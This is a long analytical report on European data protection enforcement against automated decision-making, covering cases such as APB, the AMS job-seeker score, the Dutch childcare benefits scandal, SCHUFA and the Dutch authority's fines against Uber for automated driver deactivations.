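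The government replaced the system, but it might well have done so without the notice. Demand had overwhelmed APB that summer. Before the holidays 65,000 candidates had no offer, and about 3,700 were still waiting in late September. Working groups had been discussing new admission rules since July. AFP's *Etudes supérieures* (2017) reports that on the day the notice became public, minister Frédérique Vidal said ending the lottery had been the government's choice and was now a legal obligation. The CNIL probably contributed mainly a deadline and the requirement of human involvement.

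That requirement became part of the law of March 2018 on university admissions. According to an amendment in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the law's provisions followed from the CNIL's decision. A new platform, Parcoursup, has handled admissions since the 2018 academic year, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020). Universities now had to examine applications themselves, and many seem to have turned to software again. In *Manque de transparence de Parcoursup*, a written question to the minister, the deputy Sylvia Pinel cited the Court of Auditors' criticism that local procedures were increasingly automated and that nobody read the candidates' motivation letters. The ministry had complied with the notice, but candidates still could not be sure that a person had considered their application.

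### A score for Austrian job-seekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model that estimated each job-seeker's chance of finding work from data such as age, gender, education, health and previous employment. It sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects, which was meant to influence the support they received. The AMS made the method public in 2018, and researchers and journalists criticised it, partly because being a woman lowered a person's score. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the model from 1 January 2021 unless it had a sufficient legal basis.

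The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, before it took effect. It accepted that the caseworkers made the decisions and that the score only assisted them. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of a planned tool for job centres in July 2019, as Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna point out. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the Federal Administrative Court's ruling. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established how strongly the caseworkers' decisions would depend on the score, so the lawfulness of the ban was still undecided forty months after it was issued.

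The authority intervened before the AMS introduced the model nationwide. Intervening at that stage protects job-seekers best, but it made the legal question harder to answer. Records of how often caseworkers overruled the score would be the best evidence of whether they really made the decisions, and a system not yet in regular use produces few such records.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

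The Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large sums back from them. It stored applicants' dual nationality and used nationality to select applications for checks. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million. The authority held that the administration did not need to know about a second nationality to decide on benefits, and that using nationality to look for fraud was discriminatory. The authority made no finding on Article 22. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna connect these data with SyRI, a fraud detection system that a Dutch court found unlawful in 2020, but SyRI was a separate system, and the nationality data belonged to the tax administration's own work on benefits.

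In April 2022 the authority imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, on the tax administration for keeping a blacklist called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening. The administration had no legal basis for the list, which recorded suspicions of fraud about some 270,000 people, often without good evidence. People on it could have trouble getting a payment plan for their debts.

Both fines came late. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of parents in August 2017, and the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then uncovered much of the scandal. The tax administration switched off the blacklist in February 2020. The authority published its investigation into the nationality data in July 2020 but took more than 16 months to issue a fine over it. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, eleven months before the authority imposed any penalty.

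### Who found the problems

| System | Who raised the problem | Main objection | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Kreditbank | A refused customer | No explanation | €300,000 fine |
| Hamburg financial company | Apparently refused customers | Inadequate explanation | €492,000 fine |
| KSV1870 | A refused customer and noyb | No valid exception, no proper explanation | Ban for one person's data |
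| Budapest Bank | The authority, by chance | No lawful ground, no information for callers | Fine of 250 million forints, order to stop emotion analysis |
| French admissions | A complainant | No human involvement | Formal notice |
| AMS | Researchers and journalists | No sufficient legal basis | Ban, later lifted and back in court |
| Dutch nationality data | Parents, ombudsman and journalists | Unlawful and discriminatory use of data | €2.75 million fine |
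| Dutch blacklist | Journalists | No legal basis | €3.7 million fine |

The refused bank customers were surprised because they had good credit, and the Austrian customer had emails that made the automation obvious. Someone with an average income and an old unpaid bill would probably accept a refusal as deserved, even if the software had confused her with a neighbour. Complaints therefore tend to uncover mistakes about people who are confident of their finances. People with weaker credit may need the protection more but are less likely to notice anything wrong.

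Government systems are easier for outsiders to discover than bank lending criteria, which normally nobody outside the bank can read. A public decree established the French platform, APB, and a pupils' rights association obtained its source code from the ministry after a dispute over document access, according to a text in the records of the Assemblée nationale. The AMS explained its model publicly. But this openness did not make the authorities much faster. The CNIL had known about APB since at least 2011, and the Dutch authority acted after an ombudsman and two newsrooms had.

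### Missing explanations and faulty models

An authority can establish that a company failed to explain a decision by comparing the company's correspondence with the customer to what the law requires. To show that a model treats people wrongly, the authority has to know which data the model uses, how they affect the result and how often the result is wrong. The published accounts of the four financial cases contain no error rate that an authority measured itself.

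In some decisions, regulators did assess a system's content without testing it. The Dutch authority objected to the use of a single piece of data, dual nationality. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe a similar Finnish decision from April 2019 against the lender Svea Ekonomi, which automatically excluded applicants above a certain age. Finland's authority held that age alone does not indicate a person's ability or willingness to pay, and ordered the company to change its practice. A lawyer can spot a rule like this in a list of criteria, but discrimination is much harder to find in a model that combines hundreds of variables, none of which is objectionable by itself.

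Authorities also had to rely on companies' descriptions of what their employees do. In January 2022 Spain's authority rejected a complaint against the dating app Grindr because, by the company's account, employees reviewed the signals from its moderation software before blocking an account. The decision was right if that description was accurate.

### Fines against public bodies

Only the Dutch authority could fine the government body in its case. France's data protection act rules out fines for processing by the state, and Austria's exempts public authorities and similar bodies from fines. The French notice and the AMS ban were therefore close to the strongest measures the two authorities had.

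The power to fine a public body may matter less than it seems. The Dutch fines totalled €6.45 million, but one part of the state paid them to another, and the systems had already done their damage. The French notice carried no fine, yet the admissions platform changed within a year. Political circumstances explain much of that difference. The French minister wanted to end the lottery anyway, while Austria's AMS fought its ban in court. An order works quickly when a ministry already wants the change. Otherwise, its effect depends on the courts.

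Banks have more reason to fear fines, but one of €300,000 or €492,000 is unlikely to hurt a large lender. The accounts of the Berlin and Hamburg cases mention no order for either company to suspend its automated refusals until it could explain them.

### The case for the GDPR as a whole

Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna were more positive in their 2022 review. They drew on material, including 19 court rulings, from 18 European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom and the EU institutions' own supervisor. They concluded that the GDPR as a whole had effectively protected people against automated systems, even where Article 22 did not apply. They also saw the principle of fairness gaining importance and cited the 2021 Dutch fine as an example.

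A good practical argument for this view is that, to enforce Article 22, an authority has to prove that no human took a meaningful part in the decision. The Dutch authority did not have to prove this to show that the use of dual nationality was unlawful, and the Hungarian authority did not have to prove it in the case of the angry callers. In September 2021 Spain's authority fined Caixabank €3 million for profiling customers' risk of default without properly informed consent, again with no finding on Article 22.

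The review also includes authorities that intervened because of a system's design, before it could harm anyone. In May 2021 Portugal's authority objected to a university's plan to monitor students with software that would score each student's likelihood of having cheated in an exam. Teachers would have made the final decision, but they would have had no instructions on how to interpret the scores, and the authority expected them to usually confirm the software's suggestions. Saxony's authority told the state chancellery in its 2019 report that a tool for choosing which job applicants to interview did not appear to meet the requirements of Article 22.

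However, the review measures effectiveness by what courts and authorities decided and does not follow the systems afterwards. The review counts French admissions as a success because the CNIL found a violation and demanded human involvement, but the later complaints about Parcoursup make that result look weaker. The AMS ban would also look like strong enforcement if judged only by events up to August 2020.

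### Refusals that lead to no complaint

Like the official totals, these eight decisions cannot show how common unlawful systems are. Banks and online retailers themselves estimate that about 6 per cent of credit refusals are unjustified, according to institut für finanzdienstleistungen's *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024). At that rate, a bank that refuses 50,000 applications a year makes 3,000 mistakes. The two fines in Berlin and Hamburg are very few by comparison, even though some mistakes are lawful and some refusals are not automatic.

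The selection also favours cases in which the authority found a violation, because rejected complaints rarely make the news. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna include one from September 2020, in which Iceland's authority decided that the credit bureau Creditinfo had explained a man's score well enough. Creditinfo had told him which factors lowered the score, such as his recent entries in a register of defaults. There may be many more decisions like this, and without them we cannot calculate how often complainants succeed.

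The list is incomplete even for cases with violations. The law firm Loschelder (2025) mentions a Dutch fine of €2.7 million against a financial services provider in a case it considers comparable to Hamburg's. That is more than the EDPB's total for all Dutch fines in 2025, so the fine either belongs to another year or is missing from that total.

Hamburg's authority audited companies with a strong position in debt collection, an important industry in the city, without waiting for a complaint. In October 2024 it fined one of them €900,000 for not deleting data when it should have (EDPB, *Hamburg SA conducts sector-wide investigation on credit collection services*, 2024), almost twice the fine for the refused credit cards. None of the eight decisions came from an audit of this kind. Among lenders, such an audit would also cover applicants who never suspected a mistake.

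## The Uber case and cross-border cooperation

In each of the eight decisions on lending and public administration, the authority and the organisation were from the same country. This is rarely the case with large online platforms. Uber, the ride-hailing company, runs its European business from Amsterdam, so when its software blocked drivers in France, the French authority could not investigate and fine it alone. The drivers' complaint went through the one-stop shop instead, and in August 2026 it resulted in a fine that is by far the largest known for automated decisions.

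### How the one-stop shop works

The procedure applies when a company processes personal data through offices in several EU countries, or when its processing substantially affects people in more than one. A driver in Lyon can still complain to the CNIL, in French. The CNIL then has to identify the company's main establishment, which is normally the place of its central administration in the EU. That country's authority becomes the lead authority and runs the investigation.

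Other authorities count as "concerned" if the company has an office in their country, if the processing substantially affects people there, or if they received a complaint. They can share information and views with the lead authority throughout. Once it sends them a draft decision, they have four weeks to object formally by raising a "relevant and reasoned objection". An objecting authority has to explain what the draft gets wrong and what significant risk this creates for people's rights. Saying that it would have preferred a higher fine is not enough.

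If no other authority objects, the draft binds all of them. If one does, the lead authority can revise the draft, which gives the others two more weeks to object. If it stands by the draft instead, the EDPB settles the dispute, normally within a month or two. The lead authority then issues the final decision to the company, and the CNIL informs the driver. If the authorities reject the complaint, the CNIL issues the rejection so that the driver can challenge it in a French court.

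The GDPR sets short time limits for comments and disputes but none for the investigation. The lead authority only has to submit its draft decision "without delay". Having one lead authority saves companies from dealing with 30 regulators, but it also makes enforcement across Europe depend on that authority's capacity. If the Dutch authority has five investigators free for a case, the 50 that the French and German authorities have between them make little difference unless those authorities lend some.

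### A complaint from 172 drivers

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on 12 June 2020 on behalf of 21 Uber drivers. Another 151 joined later, according to the *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) of the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Official accounts of the 2026 fine mention 171 drivers, not 172.

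The drivers had expert support from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain their data from apps and platforms. The association writes in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) that research it initiated revealed the automated deactivations. It dates the complaint to 2019, a year earlier than the authorities do. The association naturally emphasises its own part, but Sterling, in Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), also reports that its help with the drivers' data requests eventually led to the investigation. A driver acting alone sees only that his account no longer works, but comparing many drivers' records can reveal that software blocked them all for the same reason.

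The CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber B.V. in Amsterdam is the company's central administration in Europe. The Dutch authority held Uber B.V. jointly responsible with its American parent company, which Uber did not dispute. The authority then split the complaint into separate matters and decided them one after another.

### Fines for poor information and data transfers

On 11 December 2023 the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million for making it hard for drivers to learn what data it held about them. The request form was six clicks deep in the drivers' app, under headings such as "Help" and "Legal concerns". Drivers who submitted it received files that could open as an unreadable block of text, with explanatory notes only in English. Uber argued that French drivers must take an exam that tests basic English. The authority replied that candidates can make up for a bad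 mark in English with good marks in other subjects.

The authority also corrected its investigators, who had ignored improvements that Uber made to the app in February 2022. It accepted that the new menu had fixed the problem with the form. It upheld other objections, including that Uber was vague about how long it kept data and, according to CNIL's *UBER* (2024), gave incomplete information about transfers outside the EU.

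These violations made it harder for drivers to prove other complaints against Uber. LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) lists log-ins, disconnections, routes and customer comments among the data that Uber had made very difficult to obtain. A driver would need such data to show that software had blocked him.

The next fine, €290 million on 22 July 2024, was for transferring drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. The data included identity documents and some criminal and health records. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that in August 2021 Uber stopped using the standard contract clauses that companies rely on for such transfers. Uber argued that no transfer took place, because the drivers sent their data directly to its American parent company, but the authority rejected this.

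CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024) dates this violation from 6 August 2021 to 21 November 2023, when Uber joined a new EU–US data framework. The Dutch authority had told Uber on 16 April 2021 that it was investigating the company's data transfers, so the violation it later punished began almost four months into the investigation.

### Drivers whom software deactivated

Only the third fine, of €824,990,000, concerned automated decisions. The Dutch authority imposed it on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. It had also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens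 noted in its decision on transfers, *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), that an average below 4.5 out of 5 could at one time lead to exclusion from the platform.

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority treated all these deactivations as automated because no human was involved. It therefore did not have to decide whether an employee's brief review counts as meaningful, which is the most difficult question in many Article 22 cases. The effect on the drivers was clear, since a blocked driver can't earn money through the app. The authority also found that Uber had violated Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026).

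Neither the CNIL nor the EDPB describes how investigators established that no employee was involved. They may have analysed the software's logs, or Uber's documents may have clearly shown it. In the case about transfers, the Dutch authority worked largely from contracts, privacy statements and Uber's written answers. If it did the same here, the fine is good evidence of the authority's legal persistence but weaker evidence of its technical skill.

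PPC Land argues that the analysis would have been different under the Digital Omnibus, which would make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract. Uber could have argued that automatic fraud checks were necessary for its contracts with drivers, but it would still have had to tell drivers about the automation and offer safeguards such as human intervention on request.

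### Calculating the fine

The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which was about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of turnover, or almost €1.8 billion in this case. The fine was about 1.85 per cent of turnover, or 46 per cent of the maximum.

In its decision on transfers, the authority identified the violations, chose a starting amount for the fine, considered other circumstances, checked the legal maximum and then asked whether the result was effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Taylor Wessing lists the duration of the violation, Uber's size and the sensitivity of the data among the main factors. The authority probably followed the same steps in 2026, but PPC Land points out that the public summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the lack of information.

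The slow procedure probably made the fine larger. The maximum fine depends on turnover in the year before the decision, even if the violation ended long ago, and Uber grew quickly in the meantime. Its revenue in 2022 was about $31.9 billion, or €30.3 billion at that year's average exchange rate. If the authority had decided the case in 2023 and used the same 1.85 per cent, the fine would have been about €560 million. On this simple calculation, the delay added about €265 million.

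### Uber's reply

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes part of the findings. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. However, The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber told the news site DutchNews it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The difference may only be careless wording by Uber or a journalist, but the central dispute about the permanent deactivations is whether Uber ever automated them.

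Uber also says that few drivers lost their accounts, citing the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, which sounds excessive, but the violation lasted more than four years. If 2021 was a typical year, nearly 600 drivers lost their accounts over the whole period, and the fine per driver falls to about €1.4 million. These counts exclude drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, and neither Uber nor the authority has published that number.

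Uber's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If its employees really reviewed every permanent deactivation, the 126 drivers were not subject to automated decisions, and their number is a poor measure of the violation's scale. The relevant figure would be the number of temporary suspensions. Even a brief suspension can be costly, since a driver who normally earns €150 a day loses €450 in three days, possibly just before his rent is due.

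Uber also says it abandoned the practices years ago, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). This is easier to accept, since the authority agrees that the violations have stopped, but it supports a lower fine only if Uber stopped voluntarily. Uber had known since April 2021 that the Dutch authority was investigating complaints from its drivers.

Uber has appealed, and by 8 October 2026 there was no final court decision, according to the EDPB. It is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024, PPC Land reports. The three fines add up to almost €1.125 billion, none of it final. (The Dutch authority had also fined Uber €600,000 in 2018, for reporting a data breach too late, but that case had nothing to do with the French drivers.)

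### Where the six years went

The Dutch authority's decisions on information and transfers give dates for many of the steps, but public accounts of the deactivation case cover only the beginning and the end.

| Step | Information (€10 million) | Transfers (€290 million) | Deactivation (€824,990,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the CNIL | 12 June 2020 | 29 September 2020 | 2020, with additions in 2021 |
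| Referral to the Dutch authority | – | 11 January 2021 | – |
| Notice of investigation to Uber | – | 16 April 2021 | – |
| Investigation report sent to Uber | 8 July 2022 | 13 April 2023 | – |
| Uber's written reply | 15 September 2022 | 9 June 2023 | – |
| Hearing | 12 January 2023 | 5 July 2023 | – |
| Decision | 11 December 2023 | 22 July 2024 | 17 August 2026 |
| Time from complaint to decision | 42 months | 46 months | Up to 74 months |

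The transfers case has the most complete record. The CNIL took three and a half months to forward the complaint, and the Dutch authority took another three to notify Uber. The investigation then lasted two years, more than half of the total time. Uber's written reply and the hearing took less than three months. More than a year passed between the hearing and the decision.

The other authorities' comments fall within that last year. The Dutch authority had to send them its draft, but the law gives them only four weeks to object, plus two more if the Dutch authority revises it. Including the referral, the cross-border steps probably took about five of the 46 months, so an entirely Dutch case might have lasted almost as long.

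The deactivation case is harder to analyse because the CNIL says that the drivers added to their complaint in 2021 but does not say whether they had raised the automated decisions before then. If they first did so in 2021, the case took between four and a half and a little over five and a half years, which is still longer than the other two cases.

The order of the decisions may explain part of this. The authority began with the clicks in a menu and the wording of a privacy statement, which anyone with the app could check. The matter that had cost drivers their income came last, more than two years after the fine for transfers. Perhaps the same few people worked on all three. The law was also still developing. The Court of Justice issued its SCHUFA ruling in December 2023, and in March 2025 the Dutch authority was still consulting the public on what counts as meaningful human intervention.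 But that question did not arise for a company that used no human intervention at all, so the unsettled law is a poor excuse for waiting.

### A strong decision that came late

The case is good evidence that the system can deal with a powerful company. A group of drivers complained in their own language to their own authority, and a regulator in another country investigated on their behalf. It obtained internal information, heard the company's objections and imposed one of the largest fines under the GDPR. According to Reuters, only Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023 was larger. The Dutch authority did this although it rarely imposes fines. It did so in 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land, which cites EDPB statistics.

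The drivers, however, got little from the case. A driver whom the software excluded in early 2019 waited more than seven years for an authority to find his exclusion unlawful. The fine goes to the state and does not restore his account or replace his income. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action for compensation, which could take several more years. Some drivers had gone to court themselves in Amsterdam, where judges ruled on automated deactivations well before the authority did.

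An investigation can also change a company's behaviour before any decision. Uber improved its data request form in February 2022, while investigators were still writing their report, and the automated deactivations ended that same year. We don't know whether the investigation caused these changes, because court cases and bad publicity also put pressure on Uber. If it did, future drivers benefited about four years before the fine, and the delay mattered less for them than for drivers who had already lost their accounts.

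The case supports both the claim that the system can handle hard cases and the complaint that it does so too slowly. A fine in 2026 may still strongly deter large companies, because they know that an old violation can become expensive, but it does much less to protect a driver who needs to work next week. A fast order to stop automated deactivations would have helped such drivers more than a high fine, and the public accounts of the case mention no such order during the investigation.

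The case also had the unusual advantages of 172 complainants, a large human rights organisation to represent them and technical experts to help with their data. Most people whom software turns away have none of these. Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they have a right to human intervention, according to survey research by the Dutch authority that PPC Land cites. The authority might never have heard of a smaller platform that blocked 20 drivers a year.

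### Hardly any disputes or joint investigations

Most cross-border cases attract far less attention. According to the EDPB's annual report for 2025, there were 414 new cross-border cases that year and 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop. Decisions can outnumber new cases because many conclude older cases and one complaint can lead to several decisions, as it did with Uber. Some final decisions merely close a complaint, so the 572 are not a count of violations.

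The EDPB did not have to settle any disputes over draft decisions in 2024 or 2025. Between 2020 and 2023 it had settled nine, eight of them over Irish drafts. In the Meta case, the Irish authority had not planned to impose a fine, but other authorities objected and the EDPB instructed it to impose one. The resulting fine was a record €1.2 billion. In 2021 a similar ruling led Ireland to fine WhatsApp €225 million, after it had proposed no more than €50 million.

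The authorities may agree more than they used to. The nine rulings and the EDPB's guidelines on fines settled many of the questions that had divided them, and the other authorities have less reason to object when a lead authority takes them into account. Early contact can also help. In the Uber case, the CNIL says it cooperated closely with the Dutch authority during the checks and the analysis of the evidence, long before there was a draft decision.

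But we would see the same lack of disputes if the authorities were avoiding them. An authority that wants to object has four weeks to study a case that the lead authority may have worked on for years, often in a foreign language. Its staff also have domestic complaints to handle. The lead authority can prevent objections by leaving out a contentious part of the complaint, or by never finishing a draft. If the Dutch authority had stopped after the €290 million fine, there would have been no dispute about the deactivations, because the other authorities would have had no draft to object to.

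For large and well-known cases, agreement seems the better explanation. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber* (2024) lists authorities from 22 other countries as concerned in the transfers case. All of them could have objected, and a lead authority that wanted to avoid trouble would hardly have chosen a fine of that size. Avoidance is more plausible in small cases, which journalists and campaign groups aren't following and where an authority gains little from a dispute with a foreign counterpart. To test these explanations, researchers would need to know how often authorities raised objections and later withdrew them, how much the draft decisions changed, and how many old cases still have no draft.

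Joint operations, in which staff from several authorities investigate together, for example by visiting a company's offices, are even rarer than disputes used to be. The European Commission counted only five in its 2024 report, after six years of the GDPR. This looks like a missed opportunity, particularly for automated systems, because a small lead authority could borrow software engineers from a larger one for a few months instead of recruiting its own. Differences between national rules on inspections probably discourage joint operations, and a lead authority may not want colleagues from abroad to see how few people it has assigned to a case.

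### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, usually called the GDPR Procedural Regulation. The Official Journal published it on 12 December 2025. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027, which may explain the conflicting press accounts of its status.

The lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate and prepare a draft decision. It can extend this by up to 12 months in the most complex cases. A simplified procedure for easier cases has a 12-month limit. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints the authorities must accept and on the right of complainants and companies to comment on preliminary findings.

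The Dutch authority would have had to work considerably faster on the Uber case to meet the new time limits, and at least one of its other cases took longer. If the 27-month limit for complex cases had started with the notice to Uber in April 2021, it would have expired eleven days after the hearing on data transfers. If it had started when the CNIL referred the complaint, it would have expired two days before the authority sent Uber its investigation report.

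Another change requires the lead authority to send the others a summary of the key issues early in the investigation, which should make disputes less likely to surface late or never. In a case like Uber's, the CNIL could then see whether the planned investigation covered automated deactivation, and could object if it did not. At present, an authority may not learn what the lead authority has left out until it receives the draft.

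The regulation also allows authorities to resolve complaints early if the company has ended the violation and the complainant does not object. For automated decisions, this carries the same danger as amicable settlements. Uber, for example, could have restored the 172 drivers' accounts while its software went on blocking others. An authority could still investigate the system on its own initiative, but a complainant would no longer be pressing it to.

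A deadline does not add investigators, and the EDPB warned in July 2026 that rising complaint numbers were already stretching the authorities, according to PPC Land. Some authorities will probably meet the new time limits by investigating less. Under such pressure, the Dutch authority could have fined Uber within 27 months for its confusing menus and English-only notes and left the deactivations out of the case.

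## Appeals, annulled fines and rulings won by individuals

Uber's three fines from the Dutch authority are still before the courts, and any of them could be overturned. Article 78 GDPR lets people and companies challenge an authority's binding decision about them, such as a fine or the rejection of a complaint. People can also sue a company without involving an authority. Court records can therefore be used to check the authorities' work, including whether they wrongly rejected complaints.

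### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

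In October 2018 she complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse. The authority rejected the complaint almost 20 months later because it saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken Germany's law on scoring. She sued the authority in Wiesbaden, where the court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), more than five years after her complaint.

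The Court found that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a credit score. The scoring was clearly automated profiling. As for its effect, the Wiesbaden judges had established that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. A bureau that calculates a score is therefore already making an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score.

The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone. The bureau would not owe her one because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

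The Court strengthened the authorities' position by reading Article 22 as a prohibition. But it also held that judges can review the whole substance of an authority's decision on a complaint, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that they may check only whether the authority handled the complaint properly. Full review makes it riskier for an authority to reject a difficult complaint after a superficial look.

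On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information published *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), which extends the judgment's reasoning to AI systems that pre-sort job applications or suggest patients for a medical study. A person who makes the final decision needs enough time and expertise to question the software's suggestion.

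This reading gives the authorities much more to investigate, because whether a score counts as a decision depends on how each customer uses it. One bank may refuse everyone below a threshold, while another treats the same score as one of ten factors. To show that the bureau broke Article 22, an authority may have to examine the banks as well.

### Dun & Bradstreet: an order that nobody enforced

The second major ruling began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month. It turned her down because an automated assessment by a credit bureau, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her as not creditworthy. Unlike its counterpart in Hesse, the Austrian authority took the customer's side and ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the assessment.

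The bureau went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. That judgment became final, but the bureau gave the customer no further information. The city administration of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, refused to do so, saying the bureau had already told her enough.

She sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court concluded that she needed at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation. She had good reason to be suspicious, because the information the bureau had sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

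In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the claimant was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand the explanation well enough to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome, for instance that she would have passed the credit check if she had lived at the same address for two more years.

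The Court ruled that a company relying on trade secrets must give the information to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. It also found that an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2025) calls the ruling a first step, since consumers still have no direct right to see how bureaus weigh their data. An article in Privacy Laws & Business by four lawyers, two of whom represented Dun & Bradstreet, notes that the Court did not explain in detail how companies should describe the procedure and principles.

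The ruling is good for customers but demanding for the authorities. A customer who is told that her address lowered her score can't tell whether this is true. An authority can check if it obtains the model and has staff who can run her data through it. Otherwise it has to trust the bureau's description. In this case, the bureau's information had apparently contradicted the real result.

More than five years passed between the first court's judgment and the CJEU's. The authority had been right from the start, and a court had confirmed it. The process failed at the enforcement stage, which the authority did not control.

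Some customers now go straight to court. In April 2025 a regional court in Bavaria ordered a credit bureau to disclose a woman's score and explain which data affected it, how, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse, and it considered damages possible if opaque automated processing leaves a person feeling powerless. Other German judges have refused similar requests where they saw no automated decision, so the result still depends partly on the court.

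### The Amsterdam rulings for Uber and Ola drivers

The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam got a ruling on automated deactivations much earlier than those who complained to the French authority. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), a British drivers' union filed the case in October 2020, four months after the French complaint. The case concerned three drivers from the United Kingdom and one from Lisbon. Uber's systems had linked irregular trips to fraud, among other things.

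The drivers won only part of their case at first. Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands* reports that the lower court ordered Uber to share data about two suspended drivers but did not accept that Uber had suspended them without human input.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments about Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber said that a team in Krakow had manually investigated every case of suspected fraud. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody had spoken to the drivers, and Uber could not show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team ever spoke to blocked drivers before deciding whether to make a block permanent. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated.

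The judges expected Uber to produce evidence of the human review it claimed, rather than analysing its software themselves, and Uber had little to offer. This is a useful way to deal with the hardest question in Article 22, and an authority could demand the same kind of evidence from a bank.

The other judgments covered software that matched drivers with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of the requests for information but turned down one driver's. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregated level, and trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

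However, the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because people also need an explanation when an employee makes the final decision but software plays a crucial part in it. The Austrian authority had granted a request for an explanation in such a case in 2020.

Winning did not immediately get the drivers their explanations. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two dismissed drivers, one British and one Portuguese. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Unlike a fine, which goes to the state, this money was for the drivers, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by the drivers' union. The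 sum was more than Hamburg's entire fine for the refused credit cards.

The Dutch authority fined Uber over automated deactivations in August 2026, three years and four months after the appeal judgment. Uber still maintained that it had never automated permanent deactivations, although the appeal court had rejected its account of human review for the drivers in that case.

### Can courts make up for weak authorities?

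The Amsterdam case is the best evidence that individuals can enforce these rules through the courts. A small group of drivers established the main facts about human review while the authority was still working on Uber's menus and data transfers. The SCHUFA case is further evidence, because a woman whose complaint a data protection authority had rejected won a ruling that now binds every such authority in the EU.

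But these claimants, like the French drivers behind the Uber fine, had unusual help or persistence. The union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, backed the drivers. The Austrian customer fought for years over a €10 phone contract. The judgments also gave the successful drivers information about their own cases, while the authority could examine Uber's treatment of drivers across Europe.

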